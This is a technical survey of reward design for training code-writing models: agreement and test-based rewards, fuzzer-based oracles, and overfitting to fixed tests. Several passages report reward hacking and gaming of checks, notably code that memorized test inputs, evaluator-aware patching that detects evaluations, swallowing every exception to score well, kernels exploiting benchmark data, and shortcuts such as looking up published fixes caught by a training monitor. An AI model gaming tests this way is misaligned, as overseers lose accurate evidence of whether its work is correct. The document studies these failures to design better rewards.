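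Programs written by different models can still fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) collected 48 programs for one missile-defense specification, written by five agent systems in three programming languages. All had passed 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The most common mistake was to measure the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Agreement among different models is therefore better evidence than a single program, although the experiment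 covers only one specification.

### Training on agreement

Two groups have used agreement between programs as a training reward, without knowing the correct outputs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran many attempts at each problem on the benchmark's test inputs and gave a reward of 1 to programs whose outputs matched the consensus. The share of attempts that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got right rose from 30.8% to 36.9%. On problems it had not trained on, the share rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, which is within the margin of error. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. Launer and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward reinforcing wrong solutions that attempts agreed on.

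In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also had the model write the inputs, which they call probes. The model wrote ten probes for each problem, in addition to the examples in the problem statement. Sixteen candidate programs ran on the probes, and each candidate's score was the share of probes on which it gave the most common output.

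Low scores predicted failure much more reliably than high scores predicted success. Among candidates from the 4-billion-parameter model, 92% of those that scored 0.5 or less failed the hidden tests, but so did 44% of those with a perfect score. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 52% of candidates with a perfect score failed. In one problem, programs had to compute the sum 1 + N + N² + … + N^M, or output `inf` if the sum exceeded a billion. All 16 candidates agreed on every probe, including N = 2 with M = 20 and with M = 30. Two of them were wrong for N = 2 with M = 29, where the sum is just over a billion, but no probe had tested that input.

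Xu and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding agreement and mostly punished disagreement. They computed the usual GRPO advantages, set those of the top half of each group to zero, and limited how random the model's choices could become. The table shows the smaller model's results on LiveCodeBench, the competition problems it had trained on without answers.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
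|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| GRPO on the agreement score | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| GRPO on the public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Penalizing low agreement only | 36.7% | 46.3% |

Penalizing low agreement also helped on three other benchmarks without further training, where the average for one attempt rose from 13.8% to 25.4%.

The method still penalizes correct programs when programs with the same fault outnumber them. Suppose three of four rollouts write the faulty `split_batches` and one is correct. The faulty programs are always in the majority and score 1.00, while the correct one scores 0.48. Its advantage is −1.73, the same as the faulty program received when it was the only faulty one. Zeroing the top half doesn't help, because the correct program is in the bottom half.

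Exceptions would be another problem for tools. Xu and colleagues give no credit to a program that raises an error, and they exclude it when finding the most common output. That is reasonable for competition problems, where every input is legal. But if a tool were given a size of −1, fifteen programs that checked the size and raised an error would get no credit, while a single program that didn't check would form a majority by itself.

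### False alarms on correct programs

Any oracle that compares outputs can fail a correct program over a difference that doesn't matter. This usually happens with floating-point numbers, because adding the same values in a different order can change the last digits. Jiang and colleagues round to six decimal places before comparing, which removes most of these false alarms, but 0.12345649 and 0.12345651 still round to different values. A comparison with a tolerance treats that pair as equal.

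Comparing outputs within a tolerance doesn't work when the output is yes or no. Ron and colleagues used a specification that required programs to decide whether an angle differs enough from a straight line. Their reference program measured the interior angle, while programs from one Gemini model measured the angle on the other side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but under the specification's rule for comparing numbers, they sometimes gave different answers very close to the threshold. Ron and colleagues counted these disagreements as failures and attribute them to an ambiguity in the specification.

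Order can also cause false alarms. Liang and colleagues describe a test that expects records with equal sort keys to appear in one particular order, so it rejects a valid program if the requirement doesn't specify that order. Sorting both outputs before comparing them prevents this, but it would be a mistake for `split_batches`, whose batches must be consecutive, because the test would then miss a program that shuffled the items.

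If a tool is supposed to shuffle its items before batching them, the outputs of two correct versions will almost never match. Jiang and colleagues list intentional randomness as a limitation of their method. Fixing the random seed makes each program repeatable, but their outputs will match only if both programs use the random numbers in the same way. It is safer to test the property that the batches together contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

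Alarms are hardest to settle when they concern behavior that nobody specified. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built reported that a date library's `easter()` function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendar systems, but agreed that it was confusing. A version of `split_batches` that deletes items from the caller's list as it builds the batches raises a similar question, because it returns the right batches and the contract doesn't forbid emptying the list. If the harness then passed the same list to the reference program, the outputs would differ only because the reference received an empty list. Copying the input for each run prevents this, and comparing the candidate's copy with the original afterwards shows whether the program changed it. Whoever writes the task has to decide whether changing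 the input counts as a failure, and should tell the agent in the task description before training penalizes it.

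## Turning fuzzing results into a reward for the program

A fuzzer and an oracle produce a pass or fail verdict for each input, often a thousand verdicts per program. GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so how the training code combines the verdicts affects which programs it reinforces.

### The main reward shapes

Suppose a program runs on n inputs, and let pᵢ be 1 if it shows no failure on input i and 0 if it does. Its survival rate is

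S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Most rewards for programs are variations on this:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Survival rate | S |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if S = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Weighted survival | (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) |
| Gated survival | S if the program passes every ordinary functional test, otherwise 0 |

When the inputs are a fixed set of tests, researchers usually call the first of these the pass rate and the second a binary reward.

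The training code can give some classes of input more weight. If a tenth of the inputs for `split_batches` have a size below 1, giving each of them a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1 makes the guard worth half of the score. The training code can also weight failures by severity. It might deduct half a mark for an exception that the caller will notice and a full mark for a silent loss of data. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses nearly the opposite order. A program gets 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. It earns the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests it passes.

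The gate stops a program from earning credit for robustness when it can't perform its basic function. Masud and colleagues describe a similar method, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests.

### Four programs under each reward

Suppose the fuzzer draws list lengths from 0 to 99 and sizes from 1 to 10, with all 1,000 combinations equally likely. The version of `split_batches` that drops partial batches is correct only when the length is a multiple of the size. That is true for 100 lengths at size 1, 50 at size 2, and so on down to 10 at size 10, for a total of 296 combinations. The function fails on the other 704, or 70.4%.

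Suppose a group has four rollouts, and the first program is correct. The second has a badly chosen loop limit and stops after 97 batches, so it fails only on lists of 98 or 99 items with a batch size of 1. The third drops partial batches, and the fourth has a misspelled variable name and crashes on every input. If the fuzzer runs all 1,000 combinations, their survival rates are 1, 0.998, 0.296 and 0.

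The table shows each program's reward minus the group's mean, which is GRPO's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation. The gate is one functional test with five items and a size of 2. The last column uses a mixed reward from *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). This reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the pass rate.

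| Program | Survival rate | All-or-nothing | Gated survival | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.427 | +0.750 | +0.501 | +0.818 |
| Stops after 97 batches | +0.425 | −0.250 | +0.499 | −0.183 |
| Drops partial batches | −0.278 | −0.250 | −0.500 | −0.253 |
| Always crashes | −0.574 | −0.250 | −0.500 | −0.382 |

With the survival rate as the reward, training reinforces the program with the rare fault almost as strongly as the correct one. The gate doesn't change this, because both programs pass the functional test. The all-or-nothing reward separates them, but it gives the program with the rare fault the same score as the one that always crashes. If the group had no correct program, every all-or-nothing reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from that group.

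The mixed reward ranks all four programs sensibly, but its small coefficient limits partial credit only when some program in the group passes everything. Without the correct program, the other three rewards lie within 0.2 of one another, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences, giving advantages of +1.09, +0.24 and −1.33. The program with the loop limit is then strongly reinforced, much as it would be if the reward were the survival rate alone.

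The all-or-nothing reward also depends on how many inputs the fuzzer draws, because a faulty program gets full marks whenever the fuzzer misses the fault. If a program has survival rate S, the fuzzer detects the fault within n random inputs with probability 1 − Sⁿ. For the program with the loop limit, that probability is about 8% with 40 inputs and 86% with 1,000, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500.

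### What a crash-only reward teaches

If the oracle checks only for crashes, the model can raise its reward without getting better at the task. To avoid penalizing the guard in `split_batches`, a designer might decide that `ValueError` is always acceptable and that any other exception is a failure. A program can then avoid failures by raising `ValueError` on any input it can't handle.

Suppose 90% of the inputs are the valid combinations above and 10% have a size below 1. The table compares this crash-only reward with two rewards that check the whole contract.

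| Program | Crash-only | Contract, all inputs together | Contract, two rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splits correctly, but catches every error and returns an empty list | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Refuses any list that would leave a partial batch | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Refuses every input | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The crash-only reward gives these programs the same score. Checking the contract separates them, but a single survival rate over all inputs lowers the second program's reward by only 0.10, because invalid inputs are rare. The last column shows the survival rate on valid inputs multiplied by the rate on invalid ones. A program has to do well on both, so one that swallows errors or refuses every input gets a low reward.

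Multiplying the two rates can leave no training signal early on. If no program in the group has the guard, they all score 0, including those that split valid lists correctly. Averaging the rates would give those programs 0.50 and keep some signal, but it would also give 0.50 to a program that rejects every input. A designer could start with the average and switch to the product once some rollouts handle both classes.

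The staged scores in *SecureCodeRL* create a similar incentive. A program that crashes gets 0.2, but the same program wrapped in code that catches every exception and prints a default value gets 0.6, even if it passes no tests.

There seem to be no published measurements of how often training produces programs like these. The nearest evidence comes from robotics. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write robot programs. The reward covered syntax, style and whether a program could run in a simulator, but not whether the robot completed its task. Before training, none of the model's 80 test programs ran to the end. Afterwards 41 did, but 27 of those did not do what the task asked. These failures don't prove that the model gamed the reward, because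 a model with 7 billion parameters and without this training also failed the task in 26 of the 56 programs that ran.

### Partial credit in training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled comparison of the two basic rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. They also repeated one comparison with RLOO, a method like GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

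Rewarding the pass rate gave no reliable benefit. Across the four comparisons, it changed the share of problems solved in one attempt by between −2.2 and +0.3 percentage points, and lowered the share solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.7 to 2.3 points. With GRPO, one model learned faster at first under the pass rate, but the lead disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with the pass rate and switching to all-or-nothing a third of the way through training.

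Li and colleagues then looked at 392 problems for which no rollout in the group was correct, where partial credit should matter most. They applied one small update based on the pass rate and measured whether a known correct solution became more probable. Its probability barely changed. Judgments of the failed programs by a language model may explain this. In 57% of the groups, the update reinforced a program with the wrong approach and penalized one that needed only a small fix. In one example, a brute-force solution passed 84% of the tests before it became too slow, while a program with the right approach and a small bug passed none.

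The version of `split_batches` that drops partial batches also has a low survival rate, 0.296, even though fixing it only requires rounding the division up. A survival rate measures how many inputs a fault affects, so it is a poor guide to how hard the fault is to repair.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that rewarding the pass rate could work worse than an all-or-nothing reward. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. When trained with the pass rate as its only reward, it solved 29.4% of a set of Codeforces competition problems, compared with 31.6% when trained with ordinary GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of easy tests. For 53% of the training problems, over 90% of the tests were ones that the untrained model's programs usually passed. Tests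 that every program in a group passes cancel out of the advantage, so the distortion must come from easy tests that some programs still fail.

Their remedy gives a test less weight if many other tests have a similar pass rate within the group, and more weight if few programs pass it. It also adds an all-or-nothing term. The combination solved 40.4% of the Codeforces problems. The same method without partial credit, which is the fairest comparison, solved 34.7%. Adding the raw pass rate to the all-or-nothing term raised that only to 35.8%, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

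These weights wouldn't expose the loop limit in the group of four, though. Half of the programs pass the two inputs that reveal it, and half pass the 704 inputs that reveal the dropped batch. The method therefore rates all 706 tests as equally difficult and gives them the same low weight.

Partial credit also helps when some tests are wrong, because under an all-or-nothing reward a single bad test gives a correct program 0. Zhang and colleagues checked their generated tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid after automatic filtering. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with their mixed reward raised Qwen3-32B's score on LiveCodeBench from 67.8% to 68.4%. Without the filter, the gain was twice as large, from 66.0% to 67.2%. Filtering raised the score more than partial credit did, so the oracle is the first thing to fix.

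A test-based reward may not improve a model at all. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on 1,438 hard problems: whether the output contains code, whether the code parses, how similar it is to a reference solution, its score from the style and error checker Pylint, and its test pass rate. The study trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two write code from left to right, and the other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many steps. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in percentage points, for the two strongest rewards.

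| Model | Pass rate: HumanEval | Pass rate: LiveCodeBench | Pylint: HumanEval | Pylint: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | +3.1 | −0.6 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| DiffuCoder | −6.1 | −1.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| Dream-Coder | −1.8 | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues recommend the Pylint score as the more reliable default. That recommendation seems too strong. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain of 3.1 points is five problems, and each result comes from a single run. Pylint also never runs the program, so it can't detect when `split_batches` loses an item. The results are better evidence that short training on hard problems has small and erratic effects, whichever reward is used. But one of the simplest rewards, given for code that parses, cut DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%.

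### Stronger test pools

Most of the evidence closest to fuzzing comes from large pools of generated tests. A model writes input generators, reference programs produce the expected outputs, and the tests stay fixed during training.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write several kinds of input generator for each problem. Some draw random inputs within the stated limits. Others target a particular kind of answer, so that a yes-or-no problem gets inputs for both answers. For the most adversarial kind, GPT-4o first describes plausible wrong solutions, then writes generators for inputs that would break them or make them too slow. Up to eight human-written programs supply the expected outputs.

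He and colleagues compared these tests with those in TACO, an existing collection of programming problems. Among programs by a small Qwen model, 61% of those that passed the TACO tests were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed the new tests. On the hardest problems, the figures were 18% and 56%.

They then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems with an all-or-nothing reward, changing only the tests. The untrained model solved 38.5% of 105 LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt. Training on the TACO tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training on the new tests raised it to 39.4%. With ten attempts the difference was larger, at 57.1% for the TACO tests and 64.8% for the new tests. The one-attempt gain over the untrained model is about one problem, so only the ten-attempt result is much evidence of improvement.

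*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar procedure but puts more emphasis on which inputs are legal. A language model turns the problem statement into a program that checks an input against every stated constraint, then writes a generator with separate methods for ordinary, extreme and complex cases. The pipeline discards inputs that break the constraints and runs a reference solution on the rest. It then cuts each pool to about 20 tests, keeping those that catch deliberately flawed solutions written by models of different sizes. With the best model writing the checker and generator, the reduced pools caught 94.7% of the flawed solutions, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests.

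Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters then trained with GRPO on TACO problems. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems they solved.

| Model | Untrained | Original TACO tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

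Most of the improvement came from training itself, and the better tests added 0.6 to 1.4 points. Part of that gain may have come from Themis also dropping problems for which it couldn't generate a pool. Themis's benefit was clearer on KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weak tests. On a random sample of 10,000 KodCode problems, rewards quickly approached 1, so there were almost no differences within groups to learn from. The last model in the table reached only 16.4% on this sample. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised this to 17.5%, and replacing the tests with Themis's raised it to 19.4%.

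Zhang and colleagues make the most direct comparison between test pools. They collected faulty programs that pass some but not all of a problem's tests, and asked a model for inputs that make them fail. They grouped the resulting tests by which faulty programs each one catches, and picked from every group to avoid redundant tests. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with each method's tests, using at most about 40 tests per problem.

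With an all-or-nothing reward, the model scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench using these tests, compared with 65.3% using tests from He and colleagues' method and 65.8% using tests that a model wrote directly. The elaborate generators had no advantage over the simplest approach, at least with so few tests per problem. Choosing tests for the variety of faults they catch seems to have mattered more.

Adding more tests isn't always an improvement. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that its smallest test pools classified programs more accurately than the original CodeContests tests, which were four times as numerous. *CodeContests-O* (2026) found that as the CodeContests+ pools grew fivefold, the share of wrong programs they rejected rose from 86.0% to 89.4%, but the share of correct programs they accepted fell from 85.7% to 83.8%. Each extra test can fail a correct program if its input is invalid or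 its expected output is wrong, and with an all-or-nothing reward, a single failure means the program gets no reward.

Better verdicts may also do little to improve the trained model. Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating*, generated inputs with a tool that works out which values lead down each path through a program. They used the resulting tests to train a critic, a second model that predicts how a program will do. The critic's accuracy rose from 31% to 43%, but the code model trained on its predictions solved only 4.4% of problems within five attempts, compared with 4.2% with the older critic. Both models were small and already old at the time, so this result is a reason for caution but may not hold generally.

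### Rewards from a live fuzzer

All of these pools are fixed before training starts. With a live fuzzer, the training code would generate fresh inputs for every group and use the verdicts directly as the program's reward. Very few runs of this kind, if any, have been published. The survey by Masud and colleagues covers more than 50 papers up to the end of 2025. In the fuzzing work it lists, the reward goes to the model that generates the inputs, not to the author of the program under test.

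*ATGen* (2025) comes closer by training a model to write tests, then using the share of those tests that a program passes as part of the reward for a second model that writes code. Its training curves show that the code model gets a higher reward with this test generator than with an older one. But the two generators produce different tests, so a higher pass rate doesn't show that the programs were better.

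The case for a live fuzzer therefore rests mostly on the odds of catching a fault. A fixed pool of 40 random inputs has a 92% chance of missing the loop limit in `split_batches`, and if it does, programs with that fault get full reward every time the model writes them. Fresh inputs would catch the fault in about one group in twelve. This weak signal would recur throughout training, and the model couldn't avoid it by fitting its programs to a fixed set of inputs.

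## How programs overfit to one fixed fuzzer

Fresh inputs can expose a fault only if the fuzzer can produce an input that triggers it. If two programs behave identically on every input the fuzzer can produce, they get the same survival rate however many inputs it draws. GRPO then gives them the same advantage, even if one is wrong on every other input.

Suppose the fuzzer for `split_batches` draws sizes from 1 to 10. The version without the guard scores 1.00, the same as the reference program. If the fuzzer instead draws sizes from −5 to 10, with non-empty lists, that version scores 0.69. It fails on the 5 negative sizes, out of 16 in total, and passes at size 0 only because `range` raises a `ValueError` there.

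The reward from the narrower fuzzer doesn't favor keeping the guard, so any pressure for short code can remove it. Suppose the training code deducts a little for length, so that two rollouts with the guard get 0.99 and two without it get 1.00. Their advantages are −1 and +1, respectively. A penalty a hundred times smaller would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Once every program in the group has a perfect survival rate, a slight preference for short code therefore affects training as much as a strong one. Tests can overfit in a similar way, by catching only one kind of mutant.

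### Blind spots, repeated seeds and recognized tests

The guard is missing by accident, because the designer didn't think of sizes below 1 and the model never had to handle them. This kind of fault can be present before training starts, and drawing more inputs from D never reveals it.

Training repeatedly on the same random seeds causes a different problem. A random seed is the number that starts a random generator, so reusing it gives a task the same inputs every time the task comes up. Those fixed inputs can all miss the fault that stops `split_batches` after 97 batches, even though D can expose it.

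Some code is written to behave differently when it receives particular test inputs or detects signs of an evaluation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. *The Verification Horizon* classed 8.8% of the attempts in its training data as evaluator-aware patching. Those attempts solved their tasks slightly less often than average (56.4% against 60.0%), so the practice wasn't helping there. Testing with new inputs exposes memorized answers but may not expose code that detects the test environment. Finding such code usually requires reviewing the program or the agent's actions.

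### When one model writes both the code and the inputs

An input generator is more likely to miss the inputs that a program mishandles if the same model wrote both. Valentin and colleagues suspected that this might make a model's code look better than it is, but they avoided the effect in their experiments and did not measure it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, come closer to a measurement. They had models write 50 tests per problem. On problems from the AtCoder programming contests, the models' solutions did substantially better on these tests than on the official ones. But the models also wrote the expected outputs, so some of the difference may come from tests and solutions sharing the same mistakes about the right answer.

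Ma and colleagues also found that models' errors form tight clusters, while people's errors vary widely. Tests built mainly from model output missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. In training, a model writes every program, but tests can miss many bugs in those programs too. When Ma and colleagues submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to the LeetCode website, LeetCode found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Wrong expected outputs are an unlikely explanation, because LiveCodeBench runs correct reference solutions on inputs from model-written generators to produce them.

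*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how faults in generated code recur in tests that a model writes afterwards. It is therefore safer to write the input generator from the task description, in a session that has never had access to the candidate program.

### What larger test sets revealed

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known measurement of how much weak tests miss. It introduced EvalPlus, which raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT read each reference program and wrote about 30 starting inputs. A mutation-based fuzzer then altered these inputs without changing their types, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Corrected reference programs supplied the expected outputs.

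GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it. In one task, ChatGPT had to return the sorted elements that two lists share. Its program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests missed this bug, but a generated pair of lists containing 6, 8 and 1 exposed it.

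The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also picked about 16 tests per task that preserved the full set's branch coverage and its ability to catch mutants and other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on these tests, close to its score on the full set.

EvalPlus filters out inputs that violate a function's preconditions. This keeps it from rejecting correct programs, but, as with DIFUZZI, it can also remove inputs that should raise an exception, so EvalPlus can miss bugs in how programs handle them.

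Later work has found the same weakness in larger tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined fixes for real bug reports that had passed the benchmark's selected tests. Running all of each project's tests showed that 7.8% of these fixes were wrong.

Ma and colleagues studied what happens when one generator supplies more and more random inputs. On problems from three contest sites, the detection rate leveled off below 100%. Their approximate upper limit is

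1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ),

where p is the average probability that one input exposes a faulty program, and ρ is the average correlation between detections by different inputs. With that correlation, n inputs are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

The limit comes from faults outside the fuzzer's range. Given enough independent inputs, the fuzzer will almost certainly detect any other fault in a single program. Suppose half of the faulty `split_batches` programs drop partial batches and the other half lack the guard, and the fuzzer draws lengths from 0 to 99 and sizes from 1 to 10. An input exposes a dropped batch with probability 0.704 and a missing guard with probability 0. Over both kinds of program, p is 0.352 and ρ is about 0.54, so the formula puts the limit at about 55%. The true limit is 50%, because the fuzzer will eventually catch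 every program that drops batches and none that lack the guard.

GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying matrices, provide a real example. The KernelBench benchmark compares each kernel with a reference program on five random inputs, but all five have the same dimensions. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted a fault in a kernel for softmax, an operation that turns numbers into proportions adding up to 1. The kernel works in blocks and has to fill any unused places in the last block. The faulty version fills them with zero, which adds to the total, instead of minus infinity, which adds nothing.

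The fault is harmless when the data fill the block exactly. The kernel passed all 10 tests with regular dimensions but failed 6 of 10 with dimensions chosen to fall on awkward boundaries. Fresh random numbers would not have exposed the fault, because it depends on the dimensions.

Sarkar chose the faults, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied a stricter verifier to 2,638 AI-written kernels. The verifier rejected 1,487 of them (56.4%) that KernelBench's check accepted. The reverse happened for only 14. The two checks differ in more than their inputs, so the narrow range of dimensions may explain only part of the disagreement.

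Developers train models on checks of this kind. *Kevin* (2025) used KernelBench as its training environment after fixing a flaw that let kernels pass when they computed only part of their output.

### Training on one fuzzer and testing with another

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to write programs with one fuzzer as the reward and then scored those programs with a different fuzzer. The closest is a robotics paper, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), which fuzzed a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged robot. Each input describes the terrain, and a fall counts as a crash.

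Five fuzzers and plain random testing each searched for crashes for 12 hours. For each of the six methods, Kang and colleagues further trained a copy of the controller on a mixture of ordinary steps and steps from the crashes that method found. They then ran every method on every copy for another 12 hours. The table shows how the number of distinct crashes changed after the extra training, for three of the copies trained on a fuzzer's crashes.

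| Fuzzer used for training | Crashes found by the same fuzzer | Crashes found by random testing | Crashes found by MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | +26.1% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% |

Kang and colleagues cite the 47.8% increase as an example of overfitting to CureFuzz. But training on CureFuzz's crashes didn't improve robustness to CureFuzz, so that controller may have got worse overall. The QDFuzz controller is a clearer example because it became much more robust to QDFuzz but less robust to random testing and MDPFuzz. On a separate set of 1,000 random terrains, its failure rate also rose, from 1.6% to 1.9%, but that is only three more falls.

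SeqDivFuzz cuts short any run that resembles earlier ones. Training on its crashes reduced the number of crashes each of the six methods found, by 2.0% to 79.5%. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes, compared with 2,418 for QDFuzz, so the number of failures a fuzzer finds can be a poor guide to how useful they are for training.

*The Verification Horizon* trained a model that writes code, using tests instead of a fuzzer. In a run without extra monitoring, the pass rate could stay high while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. The Qwen Team added a monitor that penalized these shortcuts, and regularly updated the monitor's list as the model found new ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that relied on a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

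The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and the run supports this for the shortcuts it covers. However, the monitor that shaped training also decided which passes counted as clean, so the final figures have the same weakness as a score from the training fuzzer. An independent monitor might have found shortcuts that this one missed.

An agent can also overfit within a single attempt, by revising its program until a test passes. Researchers in automatic program repair have studied such "overfitting patches" since well before language models, as *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) recounts. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o fix real bug reports and write tests for them. Of the 229 Claude fixes that passed Claude's own tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden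 tests. The share for GPT-4o was 33.0%.

The models then revised fixes that had failed their own tests. Claude produced 22 more passing fixes this way, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, a much higher failure rate than among the original fixes. The programs that needed revision were probably harder to fix, so the revision loop may not explain all of the difference.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 larger tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. Agents nearly always passed the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Most tools that agents write for themselves are at the small end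 of that size range.

| Study | Did language models write the programs? | Did training use the check? | Was the check a fuzzer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kang and colleagues | No | Yes, through the crashes it found | Yes |

No study in the table has a yes in every column. The way the reward works gives good reason to expect overfitting to a fuzzer, but nobody seems to have measured how much programs written by language models overfit.

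### Making the training inputs harder to fit

The easiest remedy is to use fresh random seeds, which stop a model from fitting its programs to one set of inputs, provided that all rollouts in a group still get the same inputs. Fresh seeds don't widen the generator's range, however. If D contains only sizes from 1 to 10, even a million fresh inputs won't reveal a missing guard for sizes outside that range.

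Testing a wider range of inputs requires changing the generator or adding a second one. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for checking GPU kernels, draws inputs from ten families of distributions because uniform random data can miss branches. These include sparse data, awkward magnitudes, and the lengths and masks that determine which path a kernel takes.

There is good evidence that different fuzzers find different failures. FuzzBench, an open service for comparing fuzzers (Simon, Sprabery and Arya, 2021), hosted a competition in 2023. Three of the fuzzers excelled at reaching code, while two others found more bugs than average (*SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, 2023). Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap among the starting inputs from which their fuzzers reached crashes.

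An ensemble runs several fuzzers on the same program and pools the failures they find. It helps more when the fuzzers miss different inputs. If three fuzzers each have an independent 30% chance of missing a class of inputs, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the same model wrote all three from the same prompt, the figure could be close to 30%. Fuzzers written by different models, a hand-written list of boundary values and a coverage-guided fuzzer would probably share fewer gaps.

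A wider range of inputs also requires an oracle that is correct on more of them. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original reference programs, five of which mishandled edge cases such as empty lists. If a new generator produces inputs for which the reference program gives the wrong output, training penalizes correct programs.

Another option is to hide some input classes from the model. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) withheld the exact dimensions and value distributions of the test inputs. An earlier check had flagged six kernels as suspicious. Two were legitimate, since they were correct for the dimensions the task specified, and the other four took shortcuts that depended on the test data. Withholding the details removed all four shortcuts. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) similarly calls for tests with dimensions hidden from the model, after earlier systems produced kernels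 that worked only on the benchmark's own inputs.

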